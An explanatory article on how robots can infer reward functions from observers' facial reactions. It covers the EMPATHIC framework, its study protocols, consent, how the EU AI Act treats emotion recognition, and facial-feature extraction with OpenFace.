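# Learning Reward Functions from Observers' Facial Reactions to Robot Behaviour

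## The problem: inferring what someone wants from how they react

To learn a reward function from facial reactions, software analyses video of a person watching a robot work and estimates which of the robot's actions the person liked or disliked. The robot can then change its behaviour without anyone instructing it. The best-documented system of this kind is EMPATHIC, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), at the University of Texas at Austin and Bosch, described in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*.

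In one task, a robot arm sorts objects on a table while a person, the observer, watches and a camera records her face. Cans should go into a recycling bin and everything else should stay out of it. Suppose the arm picks up a red bottle and carries it towards the bin, and the observer frowns. She has not pressed a button or spoken, and she may not have noticed that she frowned. Another person in the room would probably guess that she does not want the bottle in the bin. But she may also have frowned because the arm moved faster than she likes, or because she remembered an email she forgot to answer.

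### Agents, policies and rewards

This problem is described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the program that controls the arm. The state is the situation in which it decides, such as the positions of the arm and the objects. An action is something the agent can do next, from a single motor command to a whole movement like picking up a can. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given state. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, treat the policy as the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine how the agent behaves.

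A reward function is a rule that gives each event or step in a task a number for how good it is. For the can-sorting task Cui and colleagues chose +2 for a can in the bin, -1 for any other object in the bin, and 0 at all other times. The agent's goal is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all the rewards in the task, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

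Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a can that lands in the bin at step 10 adds 2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.20, to the return. If it lands at step 20, it adds only about 0.72, so a faster arm earns a higher return.

Usually a designer writes the reward function and the agent searches for a policy with a high return. Writing a good reward function is harder than it looks. For example, a designer who gives a robot arm two points per can has probably forgotten to subtract points if it knocks over a glass on the way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore treat a written reward function as only one piece of evidence about what its author wanted, alongside other evidence from how people behave.

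Even a careful designer cannot know the preferences of someone she has never met. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that must learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, says that someone who loves to cook may want a robot to wash the dishes and otherwise keep out of the way, while someone who hates cooking may want it to make the whole meal. Even perfect motor skills would not help the robot work out which of these its user wants.

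Metz and colleagues point out that a true reward function may not exist when people's preferences are subjective and inconsistent, a complication that the rest of the field mostly sets aside. Methods that infer a reward function assume that the observer's likes and dislikes are steady enough for a single rule to describe them.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is information that a person gives to instruct the robot, such as a button press, a rating or a stated preference. Implicit feedback is evaluative information in behaviour that the person did not mean as instruction. The frown at the bottle is implicit, but it would be explicit if an experimenter had asked the observer to teach the arm by frowning at its mistakes. The instructions to participants therefore affect which kind of feedback a study collects. In several studies before EMPATHIC, experimenters asked people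 to teach with their faces. Cui and colleagues told their participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Other authors define implicit feedback differently. Metz and colleagues classify feedback by its form as well as its intention, so they count a spoken complaint to the robot as implicit because software has to interpret it, even though the complaint is deliberate. Jeon and colleagues use the word mostly to describe the options a person chose from. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, and nobody had to list that alternative for her. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) applies the term to brain signals, which a decoder turns into rewards for a simulated robot arm.

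Giving explicit feedback takes attention. Pressing a button is easy, but the person has to keep watching for the right moment, and showing the robot how to do the task takes real concentration. People who are busy with something else tend to stop giving feedback. When Candon's group gave players a button for praising or criticising a robot teammate in a video game, the players rarely used it because they were trying to play. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary et al., 2018) makes the same contrast between feedback that a person must enter by hand and the non-verbal reactions that people produce anyway.

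Explicit feedback takes effort to give, but it quickly narrows the set of possible reward functions. Suppose the reward function is a weighted sum of a few features of the task, such as whether the robot reaches its goal and whether it dirties the rug. Jeon and colleagues show that when a person picks the better of two robot trajectories (the sequence of states and actions in one run), her choice divides the space of possible weights in two, and if she chose without error, the robot can discard one side. A person who carries out the task herself narrows the space further, because she has in effect chosen her way over all the others.

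A frown about the robot makes some reward functions a little less probable but rules none out, and a frown may be about something else. Candon describes a player in one of her studies who looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life in the game, though anyone would have taken her expression for criticism of the robot. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to carry less information than explicit feedback in the same amount of time, and to be harder to interpret. The advantage of implicit feedback is quantity, because an observer can keep reacting for as long as she watches.

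### The formal problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is written ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward function, d₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and γ is the discount factor.

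Cui and colleagues define the problem of learning from implicit human feedback, or LIHF, by changing this list to

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩.

Rᴴ is the human H's reward function, which the agent cannot see. Xᴴ is the set of possible observations of the person; one observation, x, might be a second of video of her face. The observation function, Ξ, gives the probability of each observation x for a given robot trajectory and human reward function. The agent's goal is to maximize its return under Rᴴ.

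The observations are not synchronized with the agent's actions. A frown may come a second or two after a mistake, or before it if the observer sees the mistake coming. "State" is also broader than usual here and includes everything in the surroundings and in the person that affects her reactions, such as a noise in the corridor. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays the same throughout. The reactions can still change because they depend on what the observer has come to expect of the robot, so she may not frown when it puts a tenth bottle in the bin.

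An example with invented numbers shows how the robot uses the observation function. Suppose Rᴴ has only two candidates, one in which the observer wants only cans in the bin and one in which she wants both cans and bottles there. An observer who wants only cans frowns at a bottle in the bin 30% of the time, while one who wants both frowns at it 10% of the time, for some unrelated reason. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two candidates, one frown raises the probability of "only cans" to 75%, and a second, independent frown raises it to 90%. The robot's current probabilities for the candidates are called its belief. To update them, the robot needs the 30% and 10% figures, which nobody can supply in practice because they depend on the person and the situation. Cui and colleagues therefore treat the link between observations and evaluations as central to the problem.

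LIHF resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Many places may look the same, so the agent keeps a probability for each place where it might be and updates these probabilities with every new view. In LIHF, the hidden variable is the observer's reward function, even though the robot may see every object on the table clearly.

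LIHF is even closer to what Murphy calls a contextual Markov decision process, where the rewards and how the environment works depend on a hidden parameter that stays fixed, as in a video game that generates a new level for each round. An agent in such a game still receives a score, which it can use to work out the hidden parameter, whereas an agent in LIHF must rely on the person's reactions.

Partially observable problems are generally far too hard to solve exactly, but a short list of candidate reward functions makes the belief easy to compute. EMPATHIC has only six candidates in Robotaxi, the simulated driving game on which Cui and colleagues trained it, because there are six ways to distribute the game's three reward values among its three types of object (passengers, roadblocks and parked cars).

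### Learning what reactions mean, then reading them

EMPATHIC deals with the unknown observation function in two stages. It first learns what reactions mean on a task with known rewards, then uses what it learned to estimate unknown rewards from new reactions. In the first stage, people watch an agent perform a training task, Robotaxi, for which the experimenters set the rewards. The observers earn money in proportion to the agent's score, which gives them a reason to want the agent to do well under the known reward function. The experimenters label recordings of the observers with the rewards the agent received and use them to train a neural network. This network, called a reaction mapping, takes a short window of facial reactions and outputs a probability for each possible reward value. In the second stage, a person watches an agent perform a deployment task in which the environment supplies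 few or no rewards. The mapping converts the person's reactions into estimates of the missing rewards, and the agent uses these to revise its belief or its policy. The deployment task may be the training task again, with new observers, or a different task such as can sorting.

The reaction mapping's input excludes information about the task, such as the positions of objects and the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues left this information out so that they could use the mapping on other tasks. A network built to take a taxi's position on a grid as input could not use the joint angles of a robot arm. The training task, Robotaxi, gives another good reason to exclude task information, because its rewards depend directly on where the taxi drives. Reaching a passenger, for example, always earns +6. A network given the taxi's position and the map could predict every reward correctly while ignoring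 the face, and it would be useless when the rewards were unknown.

EMPATHIC's mapping from facial reactions to reward estimates ignores the task, so identical smiles produce identical estimates whether the arm has just put a can in the bin or dropped one on the floor. A human onlooker would read the two smiles differently. EMPATHIC takes the task into account only afterwards, when it matches each estimate to the event that took place at the time. Metz and colleagues argue that a robust translation of feedback into rewards should consider the feedback's context, and Candon came to a similar view after her own work with facial reactions.

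### Scoring an inferred reward function

The six candidates in Robotaxi amount to six reward rankings, that is, orderings of the event types from best to worst. To score an inferred ranking against the true one, Cui and colleagues use Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of agreement between two rankings. To calculate it, take every possible pair of items and check whether both rankings put the same member of the pair higher. If they do, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With n items and no ties there are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, and

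τ = (concordant pairs - discordant pairs) / (n(n - 1)/2).

Three items make three pairs, so the only possible values are 1, 1/3, -1/3 and -1. The true order in Robotaxi is passenger, roadblock, parked car.

| Inferred ranking, best to worst | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| passenger, roadblock, parked car | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| passenger, parked car, roadblock | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
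| roadblock, passenger, parked car | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| roadblock, parked car, passenger | 1 | 2 | -1/3 |
| parked car, passenger, roadblock | 1 | 2 | -1/3 |
| parked car, roadblock, passenger | 0 | 3 | -1 |

The six values add up to zero, so a system that picks rankings at random averages a τ of 0. Averages over many observers can fall anywhere between -1 and 1, and they are easier to read as the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is (1 + τ)/2. For example, an average τ of 0.2 means the system ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

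Tau doesn't depend on which pair the system got wrong. A taxi that confuses the two penalties scores 1/3, but it still drives to the passengers and loses little. A taxi that ranks roadblocks above passengers also scores 1/3, even though it spends the game crashing into roadblocks.

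## Recording people while they watch a robot

To train a reaction mapping, Cui and colleagues needed video of people watching events whose value to those people was already known. The events had to provoke visible, spontaneous reactions. Most of their protocol choices serve one of these aims. They ran no comparison groups for any of the choices and describe several as speculative, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

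### The Robotaxi game

In Robotaxi, a computer program drives a yellow bus around a grid of 8 by 8 squares. At each time step the program can keep the bus going straight or turn it left or right, and at the edge of the map the bus has to turn. The map starts with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. The reward is +6 for reaching a passenger, -1 for a roadblock, -5 for a parked car and 0 for any other step. When the bus reaches an object, the object disappears, and two steps later another of the same type appears on a random empty square. An episode lasts 200 steps.

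Cui and colleagues made the bus drive badly on purpose, because a bus that always went for passengers would give observers few crashes to react to. They used three driving policies, which target passengers, roadblocks and parked cars respectively. Each is close to the best possible policy if its target were worth +6. At the start of an episode, and again whenever the bus reaches an object, the program picks a policy with equal probability. If the bus reached each type of object equally often, it would break even over a long game, because 6 - 1 - 5 = 0, but the observer would see large gains and losses along the way.

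At every step, the program also has a 0.1 chance of picking again from the three policies. The new pick is often the same as the old one, so the plan changes on about 7% of steps, and the chance of at least one change over five steps is about 29%. An observer might see the bus drive almost to a passenger and then turn away. Cui and colleagues speculated that people would react more if the bus usually seemed to follow a plan but sometimes broke it. However, a frown at such a turn has no corresponding reward, because the bus hasn't reached anything yet.

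Before watching, each participant drove the bus themselves for one session that did not count towards their pay. People who are still learning the rules can't tell a good move from a bad one, and their reactions will change as they learn. The practice session was meant to remove this source of change, which would have been hard to model.

### Pay tied to the score

Because the training labels are the game's own rewards, the researchers label an observer's reaction -5 when the bus hits a parked car, whatever her expression. This labelling only makes sense if she dislikes the crash. If she is bored and finds crashes funny, she grins every time the bus hits a car, and the network learns to associate grins with -5.

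The observer's pay depends on how the robot does in the game, which should align her hidden reward function, Rᴴ, with the game's. She loses $5 when the robot hits a parked car and earns $6 when it picks up a passenger.

Each participant received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three episodes. The leases used up the whole $12, so she would end with nothing if her vehicle only broke even. After each episode the experimenters added or took away chips according to the score, and at the end she exchanged her chips for an Amazon gift card of equal value. Cui and colleagues used chips to make the gains and losses more tangible, again speculating that this would produce stronger reactions.

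Participants also chose which vehicle to lease, not knowing that the choice changed only its appearance. Cui and colleagues hoped that people would care more about a vehicle they had picked themselves, which would strengthen their reactions and align their wishes more closely with the game's rewards. They call this tactic "speculatively justified". It might also have added noise, since a participant who thought she had chosen a bad vehicle may have been reacting to her own decision instead of the vehicle's behaviour.

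During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran ten more sessions in their own homes, with friends as observers and without the pay or the practice drive. They suspect that these omissions made the results worse, although the results were still fairly good. This accidental comparison is the closest thing to a test of the pay and the practice drive, but it can't show what either contributed, because the people and the setting were also different and the bus was now changing its driving in response to the observers' faces.

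### Instructions and participants

The instructions welcomed participants to an imaginary city where people earn their living by hiring robots. After an explanation of the pay, participants learned that they would watch the Robotaxi earn money for them and that their reactions to its performance would be "recorded for research purposes".

The vague wording was meant to keep explicit feedback to a minimum, since people who know that a computer is learning from their faces may start to perform for it. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) found that people exaggerated their expressions when told that their faces would help train an agent, and that software could interpret the exaggerated expressions more easily. Cui and colleagues probably got more natural reactions that were somewhat harder to interpret.

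The participants still knew about the camera, and they knew from the instructions that their reactions to the vehicle were of interest. Some may have guessed the study's purpose and exaggerated their reactions, while others may have kept a straight face because they felt watched.

The participants also sat alone in an isolated room, so they had little else to react to. But being alone may make people less expressive. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people gave a robot fewer nonverbal signals when no other humans were present. A camera in a family kitchen might record more expressive faces, though many of the expressions would be meant for other family members.

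Seventeen people took part, mostly computer science students. Ten were men and seven were women. Their ages ranged from 18 to 28, with an average of 20. Thirteen had studied AI or robotics without working in the field, and one had worked or done major research in it. Seven owned a product such as a Roomba or a Google Home. Each participant watched three episodes, for a total of 51.

This is a small and unusually uniform group. Cui and colleagues warn that a mapping may work better for some populations than others, depending on who was in the training data. A mapping trained on 20-year-olds who study computer science could easily be inaccurate for an older person who has never used a robot.

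### The can-sorting recordings

Fourteen of the 17 participants also watched a real robot arm do the can-sorting task, with each point of reward worth $1 to them.

The researchers guided the arm by hand through the key positions of eight motions, and it then replayed a fixed sequence of motor commands for each one. Each participant watched seven of the eight. A motion took less than 20 seconds, involved one or two objects and put at most one of them in the bin. The researchers discarded replays that went visibly wrong, for example because the gripper failed to grasp an object.

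The arm's motions were fixed, so different people saw almost the same behaviour and the researchers could average their reactions. This is harder in Robotaxi, where the bus chooses its targets at random. But less money was at stake than in Robotaxi. A whole can-sorting episode could change a participant's pay by at most $2, while a single passenger was worth $6. If people react more strongly to larger sums, their facial reactions to the arm would have been weaker.

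All 14 people had already watched Robotaxi, and their reactions to it were part of the mapping's training data. The can-sorting recordings can therefore show whether the mapping works on a new task, but not whether it works on new people.

### Other ways to record reactions

Other researchers have chosen different setups, often because they were studying a different question. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam press keys to reward or punish an agent, training it to play the platform game Infinite Mario. Candon, Chen and colleagues had people play a two-player version of the arcade game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner that came over to help either early or late in the game. The players said afterwards which they preferred. Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) published two sets of recordings in *REACT*. In REACT-Nao, people played Space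 Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and in REACT-Shutter, a tabletop robot photographed people.

| Study | Told to teach? | Stake in the outcome | Role | Setting | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, EMPATHIC | No | Pay depends on the agent's score | Watching | Isolated room | Known rewards of the task |
| Li and colleagues, Infinite Mario | Yes, with keys; some also with their faces | Competition with other trainers, in some groups | Watching and pressing keys | Museum | Keypresses |
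| Candon and colleagues, Space Invaders | No | Their own game; fixed pay of $3.60 | Playing | Online, by webcam | Preference stated afterwards |
| Candon and colleagues, REACT-Nao | Yes, with keys | Their team's game; fixed pay of $10 | Playing | In person, with the robot | Keypresses |
| Candon and colleagues, REACT-Shutter | No, but asked to rate the robot's actions | Their own photographs; fixed pay of $20 | Posing for photographs | In person, with the robot | Their own ratings |

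The choice of ground truth matters most, because it determines what the mapping learns to predict. Known rewards label every event without asking the observer, but the labels are right only if the pay has made her want what the game rewards. Keypresses record her opinion soon after she forms it, but they require her to keep judging the agent, which may change her facial expressions.

A stated preference is also the person's own opinion, and it leaves her free to concentrate on the game. But it provides very little data. Candon, Chen and colleagues recorded 388 games, two for each of 194 people, but got only 194 answers, each "early", "late" or "no preference". They didn't tie pay to the outcome, to avoid influencing what the players wanted. They also didn't encourage the players to cooperate or compete, so that they could see how people naturally react to unexpected help.

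An observer who only watches has no mistakes of her own to be annoyed about, unlike the player who had just lost a life, so her reactions are easier to match to the agent's behaviour. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in real settings are usually busy with their own tasks, so software would also have to work out whether a reaction has anything to do with the robot.

Webcams make it much easier to recruit people, but many of the recordings are unusable. Candon, Chen and colleagues recruited 360 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and excluded 166 (46%). Some had asked to withdraw, some had a poor internet connection, and others had too little usable webcam data. This happened even though the study began by checking that the camera worked and could detect the participant's face.

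The 194 people who remained were more than 11 times as many as took part in EMPATHIC. Their ages ranged from 18 to 66, but 78% were women. Excluding people with bad connections may also have skewed the sample towards those with better equipment.

### Consent

Cui and colleagues recorded people only with their consent and debriefed them at the end of the session. But when the participants agreed, they didn't know what the researchers would use their reactions for, and they believed that their choice of vehicle mattered. Psychologists often make this compromise when a full explanation beforehand would change the behaviour they are studying.

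A company that sells household robots has to tell customers in advance that the robot learns from their faces, instead of relying on a debriefing at the end. Customers may then start to steer the robot deliberately. Cui and colleagues list this among the risks of their method. In their example, a hospital robot is meant to move through busy walkways without getting in anyone's way, and someone who manipulates it with false reactions could harm other people.

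Recording without consent is another concern. The method isn't limited to robots, so a company or a political campaign could film people's reactions to advertisements or messages, infer what they believe about sensitive topics, and use this to make the messages more persuasive.

Researchers who want to publish their recordings need further permission, because a video of a face identifies the person in it. Candon, Chen and colleagues asked participants to consent to the study, to the video recording and to the public sharing of their images and clips. The participants in both REACT datasets also agreed to share their data. REACT-Nao includes the raw images, while REACT-Shutter contains only software measurements of participants' faces.

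### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates emotion recognition. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers software that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged.

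Whether a reaction mapping fits the definition depends mainly on its output. The input almost certainly qualifies, since Freshfields, another law firm, lists facial expressions among the biometric data that count. But the network outputs a probability for each reward value and never labels anyone as happy or angry, so a manufacturer could argue that its software estimates how well the robot did rather than how the person feels.

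The Act's preamble makes this argument difficult. Recital 18 excludes software that only detects an obvious smile, frown or head movement, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion, and it lists satisfaction as an emotion. A mapping that estimates whether someone approves of what the robot just did estimates something very close to satisfaction. The definition also includes intentions, so it may apply to software that works out what a person wants the robot to do next.

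The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, support the same conclusion. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives "a game capturing a player's expressions" as an example of a system to which the rules on emotion recognition apply. Robotaxi is very similar, except that the person on camera is watching the game instead of playing it. A reaction mapping therefore probably counts as emotion recognition, although regulators and courts would make the final decision.

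If it does, the Act has banned its use at work and in education since 2 February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also mentions intentions. A factory owner might therefore claim that a robot on the assembly line infers workers' intentions, not their emotions. But according to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions. On that reading, a warehouse could not use a robot that learned its job from workers' frowns. A robot that stopped when a worker looked frightened might qualify for the safety exception.

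The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research. A European university could therefore still repeat the EMPATHIC study with its own students, but it could not install the same system in its classrooms to find out which teaching robot students preferred.

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is legal but counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and show that the system conforms to the Act. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses in the same annex. For systems already on the market by then, the duties generally apply only once the design changes significantly.

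The duty to inform people began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that an organisation using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, whether the software analyses their faces live or afterwards. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the organisation must tell them no later than their first exposure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

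This duty doesn't require the organisation to explain what the system is for. A shop could put up a notice saying that software is analysing customers' expressions without adding that a robot is learning from them. Cui and colleagues' wording would not meet even this requirement, because it mentioned only the recording. But the EU's data protection law also applies, and it requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their data. A company would therefore find it hard to collect reactions from European customers who don't know what the reactions are for.

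The duty to inform does not cover people who use an AI system for personal purposes. So someone whose kitchen robot learns from facial reactions would not have to tell her dinner guests about it under this rule, even though the camera records their faces too.

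## Turning video into measurements of the face and head

A few seconds of video contain millions of pixel values, most of which describe the background, the observer's hair or the lighting. Cui and colleagues had only 51 Robotaxi episodes, and a network they tried to train directly on the video learned nothing useful. So they used an existing program, OpenFace 2.0, to reduce each frame to a few dozen numbers describing the face and head.

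### Action units

Most of these numbers come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in the 1970s. It breaks every facial expression into action units (AUs), each the movement of one muscle or muscle group. A unit's number is only a label, so AU12 is no stronger than AU4. Trained coders watch a video frame by frame and can score the intensity of each unit from 0 (absent) to 5.

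| Unit | Name | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| AU2 | Outer brow raiser | The outer ends of the eyebrows go up |
| AU4 | Brow lowerer | The eyebrows move down and together, as in a frown |
| AU12 | Lip corner puller | The corners of the mouth move up and out, as in a smile |
| AU15 | Lip corner depressor | The corners of the mouth turn down |
| AU20 | Lip stretcher | The mouth stretches sideways |
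| AU45 | Blink | The eyes close briefly |

Units often occur together. Someone who raises her whole eyebrow, for example, shows both AU1, the inner brow raiser, and AU2. A coder who marks AU12 records only that the corners of the mouth moved, not that the person is happy.

### What OpenFace returns

Coding by hand is too slow for a robot that has to learn while someone watches it. OpenFace 2.0 (Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues, 2018) does it automatically, using an ordinary webcam. The program first finds the face and places 68 landmarks on it, along features such as the eyebrows, lips and jaw. It then calculates which position and rotation of a three-dimensional head would put the landmarks where they appear in the image.

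To score the AUs, OpenFace scales and aligns the face to a standard image 112 pixels square. It then measures the directions of the edges in each part of the image, such as the vertical creases that often form between lowered eyebrows. Simple statistical models (linear support vector machines) turn these measurements and the shape of the face into a score for each AU.

Some people have low eyebrows or a downturned mouth even at rest, so OpenFace subtracts the person's median measurements from those of each frame and lowers all her intensity scores by an amount based on her lowest ones. This works well if her face is neutral most of the time, but if she frowns throughout the recording, OpenFace treats part of the frown as her baseline and removes it. OpenFace's *Output Format* therefore says that AU scores are most accurate for videos of one person who shows a range of expressions.

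Some of this correction happens only after the program has processed the whole video. According to the documentation of FACSvatar, software that animates virtual characters with OpenFace's output, live scores are slightly less accurate for this reason. A reaction mapping trained on finished recordings may therefore receive slightly worse measurements when a robot uses it live.

For each frame, OpenFace returns one row of numbers, including:

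- whether each of 18 AUs is present (1) or absent (0);
- the intensity of 17 of them, from 0 to 5 (the exception is AU28, lip suck);
- the position of the head relative to the camera, in millimetres along three axes;
- the rotation of the head, in radians: pitch (tipping up and down), yaw (turning left and right) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder);
- whether the program managed to track the face at all.

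In the first row of the sample output on OpenFace's website, the head is 422 mm from the camera and has a pitch of 0.053 radians, or about 3°. The same row marks AU12 as present but lists its intensity as 0. The two scores can disagree because separate models produce them. Cui and colleagues used both scores as inputs to their network.

### The EMPATHIC feature pipeline

Cui and colleagues recorded observers at 30 frames a second and kept 35 facial action unit (AU) scores (18 for presence and 17 for intensity) and six head-pose values from each frame. They left out OpenFace's gaze estimates. Eye-rolling was one of seven gestures that had helped them interpret the recordings manually, but the features may barely capture it without gaze.

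**Subtracting the average head pose.** The raw head-pose values depend on where the camera is. Observers sitting 40 cm and 70 cm from it have different values even if neither moves, and a network could easily misclassify this difference as a reaction. The pipeline subtracts a running average of the head pose from each new frame, so a head at rest has values close to zero wherever the camera is.

**Finding nods and shakes.** No single frame can show a nod, because a nod is a movement. Cui and colleagues detect it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into regular oscillations and measures the strength of each. They apply it to the last 50 feature frames:

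Xₖ = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/50), summed over n = 0, 1, …, 49

Here xₙ is one of the head-pose values, such as pitch, in frame n of the window. The coefficient Xₖ is large if the value goes through about k full cycles in the window. If each feature frame is one frame of video, the window lasts 1.67 seconds and coefficient k corresponds to 0.6k cycles per second.

Suppose the observer nods at 2 cycles a second, tipping her head 6° (0.105 radians) either side of its resting position. Her pitch completes a cycle every 15 frames, or 3.3 cycles in the window. This frequency falls between coefficient 3 (1.8 cycles a second) and coefficient 4 (2.4 cycles a second), so both rise, to sizes of about 2.2 and 1.1 respectively. The coefficients for yaw stay near zero because she isn't turning her head from side to side. The vertical position of her head also oscillates a little because the head pivots at the neck.

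If she shakes her head at the same speed, the same two coefficients rise, but for yaw (rotation about a vertical axis) rather than pitch. The frequency shows how fast the head is moving, and the axis shows whether the movement is a nod or a shake.

The 50-frame window makes these features slow to respond. When a nod begins, it occupies only the last few frames of the window, so the coefficients are still small. After the nod ends, the coefficients can stay high for up to 1.67 seconds. A single dip of the head is harder to recognise than repeated nodding because its energy spreads over several low frequencies, as it does when an observer glances down at her watch.

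The last step, max pooling, combines each group of consecutive frames by keeping only the highest value of each feature. This lets the network's input cover a longer period without becoming much larger. Cui and colleagues do not report how many frames are in each group.

Suppose a group has five frames, and the intensity of AU4 in them is 0, 0.3, 2.1, 0.4 and 0. Max pooling keeps only the 2.1, the peak of a brief frown, whereas averaging would have reduced it to 0.56. But a frown that stayed at 2.1 for all five frames would give the same result, so the network can't distinguish the two within the group. Pooling also discards the order of events. If the observer frowns in the first frame and smiles in the last, the pooled features are the same as if she had done both at once.

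Each pooled group contains 35 AU values and 54 head-motion values, which go to the network that predicts rewards. Both kinds seem useful, since the network that received both had a lower average error in validation than versions that received only AUs or only head motion.

### How accurate the measurements are

Baltrušaitis and colleagues tested OpenFace's intensity scores on DISFA, a set of videos of spontaneous reactions in which a human expert scored 12 AUs in every frame. They measured the correlation between the program's scores and the expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) ran the same test in *FERGI* on a neural network they had built to study people's reactions to computer-generated images.

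| Unit | OpenFace 2.0 | Feng and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| AU2, outer brow raiser | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AU4, brow lowerer | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| AU12, lip corner puller | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AU15, lip corner depressor | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| AU20, lip stretcher | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 12 units | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Both programs therefore measure smiles and frowns fairly well but barely detect a stretched mouth. A correlation of 0.22 means that OpenFace's scores for AU20 account for only about 5% of the variation in the expert's scores, compared with 72% for AU12. The two programs work very differently but are inaccurate on the same units, which suggests that these movements are hard to detect or that the training data contain too few good examples of them. Blinks don't appear in the table because DISFA has no scores for AU45.

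These figures are probably higher than they would be for a new user of a robot. Both programs had been trained on DISFA recordings of other people, which resembled the test recordings. Baltrušaitis and colleagues tested OpenFace's other functions on entirely separate collections, but couldn't do this for AUs because the available collections don't label the same ones.

Head rotation is easier to measure. On two benchmarks, OpenFace's average error was between 2.4° and 3.5°, depending on the axis. An error of this size need not hide a 6° nod, because any constant part of it disappears when the pipeline subtracts the running average. Random jitter from frame to frame also matters less, because it spreads over all the frequency coefficients, while the nod is concentrated in two or three.

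Newer tools are somewhat better at detecting AUs. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to OpenFace 2.0 and compares it with two other free toolkits, LibreFace and Py-Feat, and with the best specialised models. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real occurrences that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If both shares are 60%, the score is 60. BP4D is another collection of videos with expert AU labels.

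| Tool | F1 on DISFA | F1 on BP4D | Time per frame without a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 50 | 53 | 75 ms |
| Py-Feat | 54 | 55 | 82 ms |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 60 | 62 | 38 ms |
| LibreFace | 61 | 62 | 33 ms |
| Best specialised model | 66 | 66 | not given |

The scores for OpenFace 3.0 come from the version that was best at detecting AUs. Another version, whose training balances the program's different tasks, scored 59 on both collections but is better at estimating gaze.

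The differences in speed matter for live learning because, at 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms. On the computer that Hu and colleagues used, only LibreFace could have kept up without skipping frames.

OpenFace 3.0 would not be a drop-in replacement in EMPATHIC because its four tasks (landmarks, AUs, gaze and emotion) do not include head pose. To detect nods, a developer would have to calculate the head's rotation from the landmarks or run a second program.

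### Angle, lighting and covered faces

An observer who follows a moving robot arm will not always face the camera, which then captures less of the face. Hu and colleagues measured how head angle affects recognition of eight emotions, though not of AUs. A specialised model's accuracy fell from 62.7% on faces within 15° of the camera to 57.4% on faces turned more than 45° away. OpenFace 3.0's accuracy fell only from 60.2% to 58.6%, perhaps because its training also included estimating gaze from pictures of people facing in many directions.

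Poor lighting and hands in front of the face cause similar trouble. Baltrušaitis and colleagues write that the original OpenFace struggled with both, so they gave version 2.0 a new face detector and landmark-placement method. Their tests in dark rooms and with partly covered faces measure only landmark accuracy, so they don't show how much the AU scores suffer. They also found that the landmark model works best if the face is at least 100 pixels wide, which limits how far a person can stand from a cheap camera.

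Feng and colleagues excluded frames in which the head was at too great an angle or the software had low confidence that it had found a face, because their network had learned mostly from uncovered faces seen from the front. If this removed more than 20% of a five-second clip, they discarded the whole clip. A robot could also skip such frames, but it would miss the reaction of anyone who covers their face when the robot drops a glass.

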